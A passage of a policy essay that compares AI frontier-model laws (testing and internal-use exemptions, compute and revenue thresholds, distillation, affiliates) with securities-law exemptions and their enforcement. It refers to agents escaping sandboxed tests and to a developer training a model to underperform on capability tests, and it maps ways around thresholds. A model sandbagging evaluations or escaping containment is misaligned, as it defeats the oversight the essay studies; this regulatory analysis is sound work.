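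| May 1 | Agents attempt hacking tasks in a sandbox | No new duty | Exempt, unless in real-world conditions |
| June 1 | Staff in all three offices use the model to write code | Framework's rules on internal use, and confidential summaries | Disputed; covered on Pistillo's reading |
| September 1 | Twenty partners try the model in their products | No transparency report if the main purpose is evaluation | Probably market placement if any partner is in the EU |
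| December 1 | Public release | Transparency report | All duties for systemic-risk models |

Under the first version of New York's law, giving staff access in June would have counted as deployment, and the developer would have had to publish its safety protocol by then. Under current state laws, the first public document specifically about this model appears on December 1, after agents have used it for seven months and staff for six.

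Each step before release can qualify for an exemption, just as each stage of the pump company's financing can under Rule 152. A court could use integration to look at the steps together, because the model is the same throughout, the dates are close, and the developer probably planned the December release before it began training.

Combining all the steps would go too far, because the transparency report would be due in January, before the developer could know what the model can do. Companies train most commercial models to release them, so this approach would practically abolish the testing exemption. It makes more sense to combine the partner access with the release. The partners are building products on a model that goes on sale three months later, much as Telegram's buyers were holding Grams for later resale to the public. If the partners were three security firms hired to attack the model,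 the law should still exempt their work.

Integration is less helpful for the staff use because it needs a regulated step to combine with the exempt one. If the developer cancelled the release and kept the model for internal research, there would be no release to combine it with. Internal use therefore needs its own trigger, which could be the purpose of the use or the time that has passed. No legislature seems to have compared these triggers for this problem, so what follows is an inference from the texts and from securities law.

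### A purpose test or a time limit

A purpose test would exempt a model only while the developer is training or evaluating it. For the hypothetical developer, the exemption would end on June 1, when engineers start using the model for ordinary work. That is the right day in principle, because the model then starts to affect the company's products and its next model.

The same use of a model can be both work and a test. An engineer who asks the model to fix a real bug gets the bug fixed and also learns how well the model fixes bugs. If the law depends on the "primary purpose" of the use, as the current state laws do for outside partners, a developer can call six months of work an evaluation. SB 1047's word "exclusively" would prevent that, but the law could then also apply to an honest test on real software.

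Looking at what happens to the output would make the test more objective. If the company files the results or throws them away, it is probably testing. If it puts code the model wrote into a product, or uses the model's ideas to train a successor, it is using the model. Software companies already keep records of changes to their code, so an investigator would not have to rely only on the developer's account of its intentions. Borderline cases would remain, such as a small experiment whose results improve a commercial model a year later.

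A time limit would be simpler. If the exemption ended 60 days after the first test, whatever the developer was doing, the deadline for this model would be June 30, and staff would have about a month of unregulated use. The developer could plan around the date, and the state could check the deadline from computer logs without studying anyone's motives.

But calendar time is a poor measure of how much work a model has done. In 30 days, 1,000 agents working continuously do as much as one agent would in about 82 years. A developer could finish a great deal of research before the deadline by running more copies. It could also claim that each new version was a different model and restart the time limit, much as the pump company could once have restarted its count of non-accredited buyers. A limit would therefore have to cover all versions of the same underlying model, and it might work better if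 it capped total agent-hours as well as days.

A strict deadline also encourages developers to rush their tests. The models that need the longest testing are probably the most dangerous, and the law shouldn't punish a company for being thorough. Rule 144 doesn't have this problem because waiting is usually a burden on the investor and removes some of the profit from a quick resale, whereas a developer can profit from using a model internally while it waits to release it.

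The best rule would probably use purpose as the main test and time as a backstop. The developer's duties would begin with the first ordinary use, and after 60 days the law would presume that ordinary use had begun unless the developer could show otherwise. A company still running serious safety tests could produce its test plans and results, but a company whose engineers had been using the model every day would find that harder. The duties at this stage could be lighter than those at release, and the developer could report confidentially to the state instead of publicly, to protect trade secrets.

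Neither trigger would have covered the July incidents if the agents escaped during genuine tests in the first few weeks. To cover such escapes, the testing exemption itself needs a condition. The EU's chemicals regulation ties its exemption for scientific research to "controlled conditions", and an AI law could similarly exempt tests only while the model stays inside the environment the developer set up. If an agent escaped, the exemption would end at once, and the developer would have to report the escape within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt.

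## Compute and revenue thresholds as exemptions

A size threshold exempts every model below it, whether or not the developer has accreditation, a testing purpose or an open licence. The laws in California, New York and Illinois don't apply to a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, which is below their thresholds. Even if one of those states required developers to report every escape from a test, the duty would not cover an agent built on that model. The developer also doesn't have to claim the exemption, whereas a company that sells shares under Rule 504 has to send the SEC a notice.

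According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an aim of California's thresholds is to spare smaller companies and less capable systems. This makes sense only if computing power and revenue are good guides to danger, and computing power is becoming a worse guide every year.

### The developer's status and each model's coverage

The state laws apply a compute test first and a revenue test second. According to JD Supra's compliance guide *California SB 53*, a company first adds up the computing operations used to train each of its general-purpose models. If any total exceeds 10^26, it then checks whether its revenue in the previous year was over $500 million. A company with $50 billion in revenue but no model above 10^26 operations therefore has no duties under these laws.

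The great advantage of counting operations is that a developer can do it before training starts, whereas a model's abilities are much harder to predict. At the chip speed assumed for the university example, 30,000 chips would take about 96 days to reach 10^26 operations, so nobody crosses the threshold by accident. The drawback is that the duties begin all at once. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* mentions worries about a "regulatory cliff", where companies would stay just below 10^26 or organise themselves to avoid the revenue threshold.

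The revenue test also has a delay. A company whose revenue jumps from $100 million in 2027 to $3 billion in 2028 doesn't become a large frontier developer until January 2029, even if it spent most of 2028 selling one of the world's most capable models.

Even after a company becomes a frontier developer, most of its duties depend on the individual model. In the New York State Senate's rewritten text, the framework, transparency reports, summaries on internal use and incident reports cover only frontier models.

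Suppose a large developer trains one model with 2 × 10^26 operations in 2027. A year later it has better methods and trains a more capable model with 8 × 10^25. These laws require a transparency report on the older, weaker model and nothing on the newer one. If the newer model escaped and people were injured, the developer would not have to report that either. Large companies usually publish safety reports on their main models anyway, but a report on this one would be voluntary.

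### The FRONTIER Act bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in a text dated July 22, would keep the threshold of 10^26 operations and add a test based on spending. A frontier developer would count as large if, together with its affiliates, it had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months. It would count as very large if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Large developers would have to publish a framework and hire an outside auditor every year. Independent organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would also assess very large developers.

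The bill does not appear to have become law. On November 18, 2026, Newsom was still criticising the federal government for failing to create any meaningful AI oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

The two sets of tests would sort companies differently. Here are four invented companies, each of which has trained a model above 10^26:

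| Company | Revenue a year | AI spending over 36 months | State laws | FRONTIER Act bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research start-up living on investors' money | None | $3 billion | Not large | Not large |
| Young company with a first product | $60 million | $1.5 billion | Not large | Large |
| Retail chain with its own model | $20 billion | $400 million | Large | Not large |
| Leading AI company | $10 billion | $30 billion | Large | Very large |

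The bill handles the second and third companies better than the state laws do, because AI spending is a better indicator of risk than grocery sales. It also applies its tests on the first day of each month, so a fast-growing company can't stay exempt until the calendar year ends. But both approaches exempt the start-up, which could be running a very capable model on its own research. Money from investors isn't revenue, and the bill covers only companies that meet both its revenue test and its spending test. Dropping the revenue test would close this gap, and a company that can spend $1 billion on AI can pay for an audit.

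The bill would require a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to review its thresholds at least every two years. The Under Secretary could raise them by regulation but could not lower them, even though the factors they must consider include "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Those advances let a developer build an equally capable model with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold. If the Under Secretary concluded that dangerous models now took only 10^25 operations, they could only leave the threshold unchanged and publish the reasons.

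There is a case for letting officials raise the thresholds but not lower them. Computing gets cheaper and prices rise, so a fixed threshold can bring in companies that Congress never meant to cover. A small developer might also fear that an official will lower the threshold after the developer has planned its next model. But Congress could allow reductions with a long notice period, and under the bill, changes already take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

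### How efficiency lowers the line's coverage

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Some of them advanced the frontier of what models can do.

The comparison with the legal threshold is fair. The opening post of *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first run, which the state laws also count. Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, points out that "most" still allows the largest models, such as Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, to exceed the threshold. If even one does, Anthropic is a large frontier developer, but its smaller models remain uncovered.

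The best available estimate of the trend comes from Ho and colleagues (2025), who used scores from many benchmarks to compare models on a single scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They put the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year, meaning that each year developers need about a sixth as many operations to reach the same level. After two years, the work of 10^26 operations takes

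10^26 ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 operations.

With the chip prices from the university example, the cost falls just as quickly:

| Years later | Operations for the same ability | Cost of computing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $140 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | $23 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | $3.9 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $640,000 |

These figures are rough because the sixfold rate is an average, and some improvements may help only very large training runs or depend on data that a small company can't get. Even at a threefold rate, the figure after two years would be 1.1 × 10^25, still only about a ninth of the threshold.

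Inflation cut the real value of the accredited investor limits in Rule 501 by two-thirds over four decades, whereas a compute threshold that erodes sixfold a year loses the same share in a little over seven months.

If developers keep using more computing power, a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations could still cover the most capable models for some time. That may be enough if legislators want to monitor whichever models are the most advanced. But the state laws define catastrophic risk in absolute terms, by the number of casualties or the cost of the damage. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is no safer because a competitor has since released a better one. By that definition, the threshold exempts more risk every year, even if no one tries to evade it.

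### Splitting a training run

A threshold also gives developers a reason to divide a large project into smaller ones. The state laws address the simplest version of this by counting the original training run and the developer's later modifications together. If a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^25 operations and then uses 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, neither stage exceeds the threshold alone, but the total of 1.1 × 10^26 does, so the model is covered. Adding up operations is simpler than the five-factor test securities lawyers once had to apply to decide whether two offerings were really one.

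Distillation is harder to catch, because it produces a separate model. The developer trains a large model, then uses its answers to train a smaller one with similar abilities. If the smaller model takes 3 × 10^25 operations to train, it is well below the threshold, however many operations went into the larger one. Developers have good commercial reasons to do this, since a small model is cheaper to run. They may well sell the small model to millions of customers and use the large one mainly for training.

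New York's legislature anticipated this. The State Senate's first version of the RAISE Act covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's computing cost more than $5 million. At $2 a chip-hour, $5 million pays for about 3.6 × 10^24 operations. The model in the example, at about $42 million, would have been covered. The rewritten law has no such clause. Some law firms' summaries still describe distilled models as covered, but nothing in the law's text supports that.

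The first version had a different weakness. It covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, counting only the computing for the "final training run" at average market prices. If chip prices fell from $2 an hour to $1.40, a run of exactly 10^26 operations would cost about $97 million, so the law would not have covered a model just over the compute threshold. A developer that trained a model in two stages, costing $83 million and $69 million, could also have argued that only the second was the final run, which would have put the model below the cost threshold. The rewritten law therefore handles divided training better but distillation worse.

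| Project | New York, first version | New York, rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| Base run of 6 × 10^25, then 5 × 10^25 by the same developer | Unclear, because of the cost test | Covered |
| Model distilled from a frontier model with 3 × 10^25 | Covered | Not covered |
| Model distilled from a frontier model with 2 × 10^24 | Not covered, at about $2.8 million | Not covered |
| Base run of 6 × 10^25, then 5 × 10^25 by an unrelated company | Unclear | Probably nobody has the duties |

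The last row raises the same problem as when someone modifies another company's open model. The two stages together use more than 10^26 operations, so the result may well be a frontier model. But a frontier developer must itself have used, or intended to use, enough computing to meet the threshold, and on the most natural reading neither company has.

A legislature could also count some of the teacher model's computing towards the smaller model's total. Generating trillions of words of training text with a large model takes a lot of computing, and the state laws don't specify whether to include it. A recital of the EU AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count towards the EU's threshold. Including it wouldn't put every distilled model over a threshold, because a few billion well-chosen words may be enough to pass on a particular skill. The old New York clause was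 simpler, and a version of it with a limit in operations instead of dollars would not depend on chip prices.

### Affiliates and where they stop

Companies can also try to stay under a revenue threshold by dividing themselves. A group with $2 billion in revenue might move its AI laboratory into a subsidiary that sells almost nothing. This would not work in New York, because the revenue of affiliates counts too. An affiliate is anyone who, "directly or indirectly", controls the developer, is controlled by it or is under common control with it.

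Affiliates count only towards the revenue threshold, so a group might try to stay under the compute threshold by dividing the training between subsidiaries, with one training the base model and another doing the reinforcement learning. But New York's law defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", and two subsidiaries that follow a single training plan would seem to fit that description. The group would then be one developer that had used all the compute.

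The FRONTIER Act bill is looser, apparently by accident. It defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another, or is controlled by it, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this definition includes a company two levels below the parent but excludes a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. A court might well correct this, but adding "directly or" to the definition would fix it without a lawsuit.

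Both definitions depend on control, so they do not count the revenue of companies linked only in other ways. A large technology company could supply all of a laboratory's chips, own 30% of its shares without controlling it, and hold the exclusive right to sell its models. The laboratory might report $80 million in revenue while the technology company earned billions from the same models. Unless the contracts amounted to control, the laboratory would not be a large frontier developer under the state laws. The technology company would not be a frontier developer at all, because it had not trained any models.

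Extending affiliate status to every investor or customer would go too far, since nearly every AI company depends on a few suppliers of chips and cloud computing. A narrower rule could count the revenue that anyone earns from selling the developer's frontier models. That would measure how widely people use the models, which is more relevant to risk than share ownership.

### What public companies do near a size limit

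Researchers have closely studied how companies behave near one threshold in securities law. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required public companies to assess their internal financial controls and pay an auditor to check the assessment. The SEC repeatedly postponed these requirements for companies whose public float, the market value of the shares held by outsiders, was below $75 million.

Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) compared companies below the limit with control groups in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*. They found that some of the small companies had apparently tried to stay small to keep an exemption that was meant to save them money. These companies invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. They also published more bad news and reported lower earnings, which tends to hold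 down the share price and therefore the float.

*Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) uses bunching estimation to measure the cost of regulation from how companies avoid the thresholds that trigger it. If companies avoid a threshold, there will be more of them just below it and fewer just above it than a smooth distribution of sizes would predict. The size of this distortion shows how much growth they were willing to give up. The study found significant bunching at several thresholds based on public float, introduced between 1992 and 2012. It estimated that disclosure and governance rules cost the median public company about 4% of its market value, but that these costs explain only a small part of the fall in the number of listed companies.

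A compute threshold would be much easier to stay under than a float threshold, because a developer chooses the size of a training run, while a company's float changes with its share price. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations could cut it by 10% to 9.9 × 10^25. Efficiency gains of sixfold a year would make up for that cut in about three weeks.

So far, developers have little reason to stay below the thresholds deliberately. The reports cost little compared with the training run, and it would be foolish to turn away $20 million of sales to avoid writing a framework. The incentive will grow if the duties expand to include expensive audits or independent testing that delays a release.

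Kaplan's figures do not look like bunching, and efficiency is a simpler explanation. The LessWrong post quotes a further remark that in many cases the Claude models used "considerably less" than 10^26, whereas a company trying to avoid the threshold would do better to stop just short of it. A regulator couldn't test this statistically, because only a few developers train models anywhere near 10^26, while Ewens and colleagues had data on thousands of companies. The regulator would have to ask each developer why it chose the size it did.

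### A lower line, or no line

The obvious response to drift is to lower the threshold, and a lower one is already under discussion. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) describes a draft written by Anthropic that was circulating in Congress in October. The draft would treat models above 10^25 operations as frontier models, the same threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

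David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, objects that such a law would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued on November 30 that the costs would fall on smaller developers and give richer laboratories an advantage. He put the leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

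Four days later, Kaplan's essay undercut that last figure, at least for Anthropic, since models below 10^26 operations are less than ten times above the proposed line. Sacks's main point still holds. A run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million today, which a well-funded start-up can afford, and it will cost less each year. It is also fair to ask whether Anthropic should draft the rule, since it can afford compliance more easily than its smaller competitors.

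Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem for long either. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, models trained with 10^25 operations will match today's 10^26 models after about 15 months. If the threshold fell automatically with efficiency, it would reach 4.6 × 10^23 operations in three years. A training run of that size would cost $640,000, so the law would cover university departments and companies with a dozen staff. Legislators therefore have to choose between a fixed threshold that misses a growing number of capable models and a falling one that covers a growing number of small developers.

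California may be moving away from size exemptions. The Governor of California's November recommendations propose baseline standards that all AI companies must follow and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Applying these requirements literally would heavily burden a company with four employees and a harmless model, so some exemption would probably have to return in another form. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie report with Scott Singer as lead writer, treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

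### Tests of capability

A law could apply to models with dangerous capabilities, however they were trained. This is closest to what legislators care about, and it would deal with both efficiency and distillation. It would also address a concern raised by the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group. According to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*, the group warned that using the cost of computing to identify risky models could label harmless systems as dangerous and overlook smaller models with real risks.

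Under a pure capability test, somebody has to test the model before anyone knows whether the law applies. A developer can't do this before training, and benchmarks stop being useful within a year or two. A developer might also test carelessly, or train the model to do badly on the questions that matter. Rule 501 exists largely because companies wanted a test they could apply in advance, and a pure capability test would bring back the uncertainty that the rule removed.

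Kaplan's essay discusses pretraining loss as another measure, though for voluntary limits rather than for deciding whom a law covers. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories agree on common limits based partly on this measure. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, and a lower figure is better. Better training methods reduce the loss for a given amount of computing, so the capability allowed under a limit on loss would change much less over time than under a limit on operations.

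But Kaplan also notes that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. A developer could keep a model's loss at a permitted level and still use reinforcement learning to make it much better at hacking. Loss also depends on which text the model is tested on, so a law would need a standard set of test text that developers could not train on.

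The more practical arrangement is to use training compute to decide which models need a short test, and the test results to decide which developers have the full duties. A developer might have to run a standard set of biology and hacking tests on any model trained with more than 10^25 operations or distilled from a frontier model. If the model did no better than those anyone can already download, the developer would have no further duties. A start-up would then need some days of work instead of a compliance department. The EU already has part of this arrangement, since the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk.

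### Rules for companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose basing the law's coverage on traits of the company, such as its spending on AI research and development, instead of on the compute used to train a single model. They argue that training compute is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do, and that many of the risks come from how a company behaves as a whole, including how it guards its weights and uses models internally.

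Such a rule would close most of the gaps above for large companies. It would cover Anthropic's smaller models because Anthropic made them, and it would also cover a distilled model, without anyone having to count operations. The FRONTIER Act bill borrows the spending test, but its framework duty still applies only to models above 10^26 operations.

A rule based on company size would exempt a small company that trains a dangerous model cheaply, and the efficiency figures suggest that such companies will become more common. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, was sceptical of thresholds based only on the developer's size. It considered training compute the most attractive cost measure for now, but favoured combining it with other measures. Supporters of company-based rules can reply that the largest companies usually reach a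 new ability first, so rules for them give everyone else some warning. That warning would be short, because the best open-weight models are only some months behind.

### Scheduled revision and clauses against evasion

All three approaches need updating, and the existing laws mostly rely on reports to prompt it. According to the website of AI CERTs, a training company, California's Department of Technology is to study whether the compute and revenue thresholds still capture the frontier. In New York, the office that administers the law must publish an annual report from January 2028 with any changes it recommends, but neither body's recommendations can change a threshold by themselves.

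The SEC had the power to change the accredited investor limits, yet its reviews of them show that a duty to review may achieve little. An AI law could instead set a default change that takes effect by a deadline unless the agency justifies a different one. For instance, the compute threshold might fall by half each year unless the agency published evidence that a higher one was safe. That is slower than the estimated drift, but it would give small developers time to prepare, and the agency's inaction would no longer widen the exemption.

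Anti-evasion clauses have a more limited use. A rule like Regulation D's ban on a "plan or scheme to evade" would help against a group that split a training run between two friendly companies, but not against a developer that honestly found a way to train a better model with fewer operations. Since most of the drift comes from such progress, a law needs a rule that doesn't depend on motive.

One such rule would use the tests that large developers already run. If a large frontier developer's new model did as well on the developer's catastrophic-risk tests as its weakest covered model, the new model would be covered too, however much compute its training had used. The 8 × 10^25 model from the earlier example would then need a transparency report, and so would a distilled model that kept its teacher's dangerous capabilities. Somebody would still have to check that the developer had run the tests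 properly.

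## How securities exemptions are policed

A company usually decides for itself whether it qualifies for a securities exemption, and no official checks before it sells. Securities law relies instead on consequences after the sale, which can range from a small fine for missing paperwork to having to refund every buyer.

Exemptions are easier to police because the company has to prove that one applied. A buyer who sues under section 5 only has to show that the company sold the security by mail, telephone or some other interstate means without registering it. The Supreme Court placed the burden of proving an exemption on the company in the Ralston Purina case, calling this "fair and reasonable".

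This matters most when records are missing. Suppose a company treated all 60 of its buyers as accredited but has signed questionnaires from only 52. The other eight may well have been accredited, but if the company can't show why it believed they were, it could lose the exemption for the whole offering. An honest company can avoid this by keeping a signed questionnaire from each buyer.

### Form D

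A company that sells under Regulation D must file Form D with the SEC within 15 days of the first sale. The form names the company, its directors and executives, and anyone it pays to find investors. It also states which exemption the company is claiming, how much it wants to raise and how much it has sold so far. Filing is free, and anyone can read the form online.

When Regulation D began in 1982, a company that failed to file Form D lost its exemption, even if it had treated every buyer properly. The SEC dropped that condition in 1989. Seward & Kissel's *SEC Brings Charges for Failure to File Form D Notice* explains that a company that never files still keeps its exemption, and that a Rule 506 offering also stays exempt from state registration. Under Rule 507, a company can lose the use of Regulation D for not filing, but only after the SEC has gone to court and obtained an order for it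 to stop breaking the filing rule.

For years the SEC rarely brought a case over a missing Form D alone, and according to Foley (2025), the private equity industry commonly assumed that it wouldn't. On December 20, 2024, the SEC announced settlements with three firms. *Don't Forget Form D* lists the penalties as $60,000 for the investment adviser GRID 202, $195,000 for Pipe Technologies and $175,000 for Underdog Sports Holdings. BCLP's *SEC Enforcement Actions for Failure to File Form D* puts the offerings at nearly $300 million, so the penalties were about $1.40 for every $1,000 raised. Foley notes that the companies may also have advertised, so these cases may not show that the SEC will punish a company whose only violation is a late form.

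SEC economists have estimated how many Form D filings are missing by checking the filings against brokers' reports of private placements to FINRA and fund advisers' own filings. In 2013 they estimated that as many as 10% of eligible offerings had no Form D. *Public & Private Offerings* (2026) counts 34,553 Regulation D offerings in 2025, and if those were 90% of the true number, about 3,800 would be missing. The real gap could be larger, because the economists could only check offerings that involved a broker or a registered adviser, who ought to know about the form. A start-up that raises money from its founders' friends may never have heard of it.

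Some companies can also lawfully avoid filing Form D by relying directly on section 4(a)(2), which requires no notice and lets them keep the size of their fundraising from competitors. freewritings.law's *Staff Report from the Office of the Advocate for Small Business* (2026) points out that investment banks prefer section 4(a)(2) to Rule 506(b), so many large private placements also go unreported on Form D.

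Form D would be more useful if it were complete. Crowdfund Insider's *SEC Shares Exempt Offering Numbers* notes that companies don't have to report the final amount they raise. In July 2013 the SEC proposed requiring companies to file one form before any advertising and another when the offering closed, and banning those that did not file from using Rule 506 for a year. The ban would have cost a growing company far more than a $195,000 penalty, but the SEC never adopted the proposal.

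### Forgiving small mistakes

Losing an exemption over a trivial error would be harsh, so in 1989 the SEC also adopted Rule 508. Under this rule, a company keeps its exemption against a particular buyer if it meets three conditions:

- The requirement it broke was not directly intended to protect that buyer.
- The mistake was insignificant to the offering as a whole.
- The company made a good-faith and reasonable attempt to comply with all the requirements.

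For example, a company sells to 20 non-accredited investors but sends the required disclosure document to only 19 of them because a clerk mistypes an address. The other buyers probably can't use the mistake to get their money back, but the investor who didn't receive the document can, because it was meant to protect that person.

Under Rule 508, advertising a Rule 506(b) offering or selling to more than 35 non-accredited buyers always counts as a significant violation. Rule 508 protects companies only against private claims, so the SEC can still act on a mistake that a court would forgive in a buyer's lawsuit. This division is sensible because a buyer who regrets an investment has a strong reason to look for technical errors, while the SEC has little to gain from punishing trivial ones.

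### Barring people with a record

Since September 2013, Rule 506(d) has barred companies from using the Rule 506 exemption if certain people connected with the offering have a history of financial misconduct. According to the SEC's *Disqualification of Felons and Other "Bad Actors" from Rule 506 Offerings* (2013), these people include directors, executives, anyone with at least 20% of the votes, and anyone paid to find investors. Disqualifying events include criminal convictions connected with selling securities, usually within the past ten years, and certain court injunctions within the past five.

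An SEC order to stop breaking section 5 also triggers the bar for five years, but an order over a missing Form D does not. Offences from before the rule took effect don't trigger the bar, though the company has to tell buyers about them.

A company can often escape the bar by removing the offender. A start-up whose finance director has a fraud conviction can dismiss the director and then raise money as usual. The bar therefore mainly hurts the offender, who becomes a liability to any employer that needs private capital. Congress probably wanted this, since the start-up's other staff may have done nothing wrong.

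The bar has several gaps. A company keeps its exemption if it did not know about the offence and could not have found out with reasonable care. The SEC can waive the bar, and so can the court or regulator that issued the original order. According to the National Law Review, the SEC has granted some waivers when settling its own cases. This presumably favours large banks, whose lawyers can negotiate a waiver along with the penalty, over small promoters, who may not know to ask for one.

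A company barred from Rule 506 can also turn to another exemption. projectfinance.law's *Demystifying How the New Rule 506 "Bad Actor" Disqualification Impacts Private Funds* notes that the bar doesn't affect the section 4(a)(2) exemption. The company would lose the certainty of Rule 506 and the rule's protection from state registration. Those losses matter much less to someone selling to a dozen acquaintances in one state than to a fund with investors in 20 states.

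### What buyers can claim

Section 12(a)(1) of the 1933 Act gives a buyer in an unlawful unregistered sale the right to undo it (rescission). The buyer returns the security and gets back the price plus interest, minus any income received from it. A buyer who has sold at a loss can claim damages instead. The buyer does not have to prove that the company lied or that the missing registration caused the loss.

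Suppose a company raises $10 million under Rule 506(b) from 60 people, 36 of whom are not accredited. The last of these invested $20,000. The company has exceeded the limit of 35 by one person, and Rule 508 can't help, so all 60 buyers can claim. With interest at 6% a year, this is their position after nine months:

| Value of the shares | Exemption valid | Exemption lost |
|---|---|---|
| $15 million | Buyers have gained $5 million | Buyers keep their shares and their gain |
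| $5 million | Buyers have lost $5 million | Buyers return the shares for $10.45 million |

In the bad case, the company pays $10.45 million for shares worth $5 million. It loses $5.45 million, more than 270 times what the extra buyer invested.

If the company loses the exemption, the buyers in effect hold a free option to sell their shares back. For shares with a volatility of 60% a year, a standard pricing model values a one-year option at about 24% of the purchase price, or $2.4 million on a $10 million sale. Even if the company puts the chance of losing the exemption at only 5%, the expected cost is about $120,000, so it would be worth paying a lawyer $50,000 to remove that risk.

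The threat works well against a solvent company that plans to stay in business, but much less well against a fraudster or a company that has spent the money. If only $2 million were left, the 60 buyers would get about 19 cents for each dollar owed, before any other creditor was paid. They could also sue the people who controlled the company and promoters who solicited the sales for gain, but this would help only if those people had money left.

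NASAA (2025), the association of state and provincial securities regulators, describes a Maryland case that shows the problem. Prosperity Partners and related companies sold at least $25 million of notes and shares to at least 585 non-accredited investors from Nigerian and Cameroonian immigrant communities. They promised returns of 6% a month, enough to double an investor's money in a year. The sellers were unregistered and disclosed none of the risks, so the buyers presumably had a strong legal case. But the sellers filed for bankruptcy, and even the state's $17.2 million penalty was deferred.

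The other limit is that a buyer generally has to sue under section 12(a)(1) within one year of the violation. Start-ups often take several years to fail, and by then the buyer can no longer bring this claim, even if the company never qualified for its exemption.

### Fraud and *Gustafson*

A buyer in an exempt sale can also sue over a false or misleading statement under Rule 10b-5, the main fraud rule. The buyer has to show that the seller acted knowingly or recklessly, that the buyer relied on the statement, and that it caused the loss. This is much harder than showing that a company sold to 36 people when the limit was 35.

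Section 12(a)(2) gives buyers an easier claim over false statements in a prospectus or a related oral communication. The buyer doesn't have to prove reliance or intent, and the seller has to prove that it took reasonable care. For decades buyers tried to use the section in private sales too.

The Supreme Court largely ended that in *Gustafson v. Alloyd* (1995). Three shareholders had sold a packaging company to a group of investors for about $18.7 million plus an adjustment. When an audit showed that profits were lower than estimated, the buyers asked to undo the purchase. They argued that the sale contract was a prospectus, because the 1933 Act defines the word to include any "communication" that offers a security for sale. The Court held, by five votes to four, that a prospectus is a document describing a public offering, so a privately negotiated contract isn't one.

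The majority thought Congress could not have meant every private contract to carry such strict liability, while the dissenters thought the definition plainly covered private contracts. Whichever reading was better, the result is an odd way to police exemptions, because buyers in a private placement get less information than buyers in a registered offering and also have a weaker claim if that information is false. The usual defence is that private buyers can demand contractual promises from the seller, as the buyers of the packaging company did. That works for a group spending $18.7 million, but few individuals investing $25,000 can negotiate their own terms.

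The SEC can act where private buyers can't, by seeking penalties and making wrongdoers give up their profits. Deliberate violations can also lead to prison. In June, the Supreme Court unanimously held in *Sripetch v. SEC* that the SEC can recover profits from unlawful activity without showing that any investor lost money (Nutter, 2026). The ruling matters most when the shares rise, because buyers then have no reason to sue.

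### How many cases regulators bring

The SEC is bringing fewer cases. It brought 583 in the 2024 fiscal year and 456 in 2025, according to the National Law Review's *Key Takeaways from the SEC Division of Enforcement's FY2025 Results* (2026). In the year to September 2026 it brought 348, 40% fewer than two years earlier (SEC, 2026). Its chairman, Paul Atkins, said such counts aren't the most telling measure, which is fair because one large fraud case can matter more than 50 late forms. But the SEC now emphasises fraud and other serious violations, so another round of cases over missing forms looks unlikely. Brattle's *First Half of FY26 SEC Enforcement Activity* (2026) found that overdue filings of all kinds made up only 4% of cases.

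Several of the year's cases involved people selling access to shares in well-known private companies. Randall (2026), in *SEC and state regulators tighten grip on fraud in fiscal 2026*, describes charges against Andrew Spaventa over an alleged $74 million scheme, run by telephone salespeople, to sell such shares to retail investors with hidden fees. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for July 2026* (2026) covers a property company accused of raising at least $152 million from more than 5,500 retail investors through fraudulent, unregistered sales. The SEC relies heavily on tips about such schemes. Randall reports about 26,000 whistleblower tips in the fiscal year and awards of more than $158 million to 65 people.

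State regulators bring more cases than the SEC does. NASAA surveyed regulators in 49 states and territories and counted 152 investigations and 47 enforcement actions in 2024 over offerings that relied on Rule 506(b). The 47 actions were about 4% of the 1,183 the states brought in total. Companies filed about 32,500 new Regulation D notices that year, so the states brought roughly one Rule 506(b) action for every 690 new Regulation D offerings.

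That ratio is a poor measure of how common fraud is. Most cases concern offerings from earlier years, and regulators mainly learn about frauds that have already collapsed. Many fraudsters also never claim an exemption. The states separately reported 223 actions over unregistered securities, which may include some of the 47. The highlights in NASAA's *Enforcement Statistics* (2026) show 1,036 actions of all kinds in 2025 but give no separate figure for private placements.

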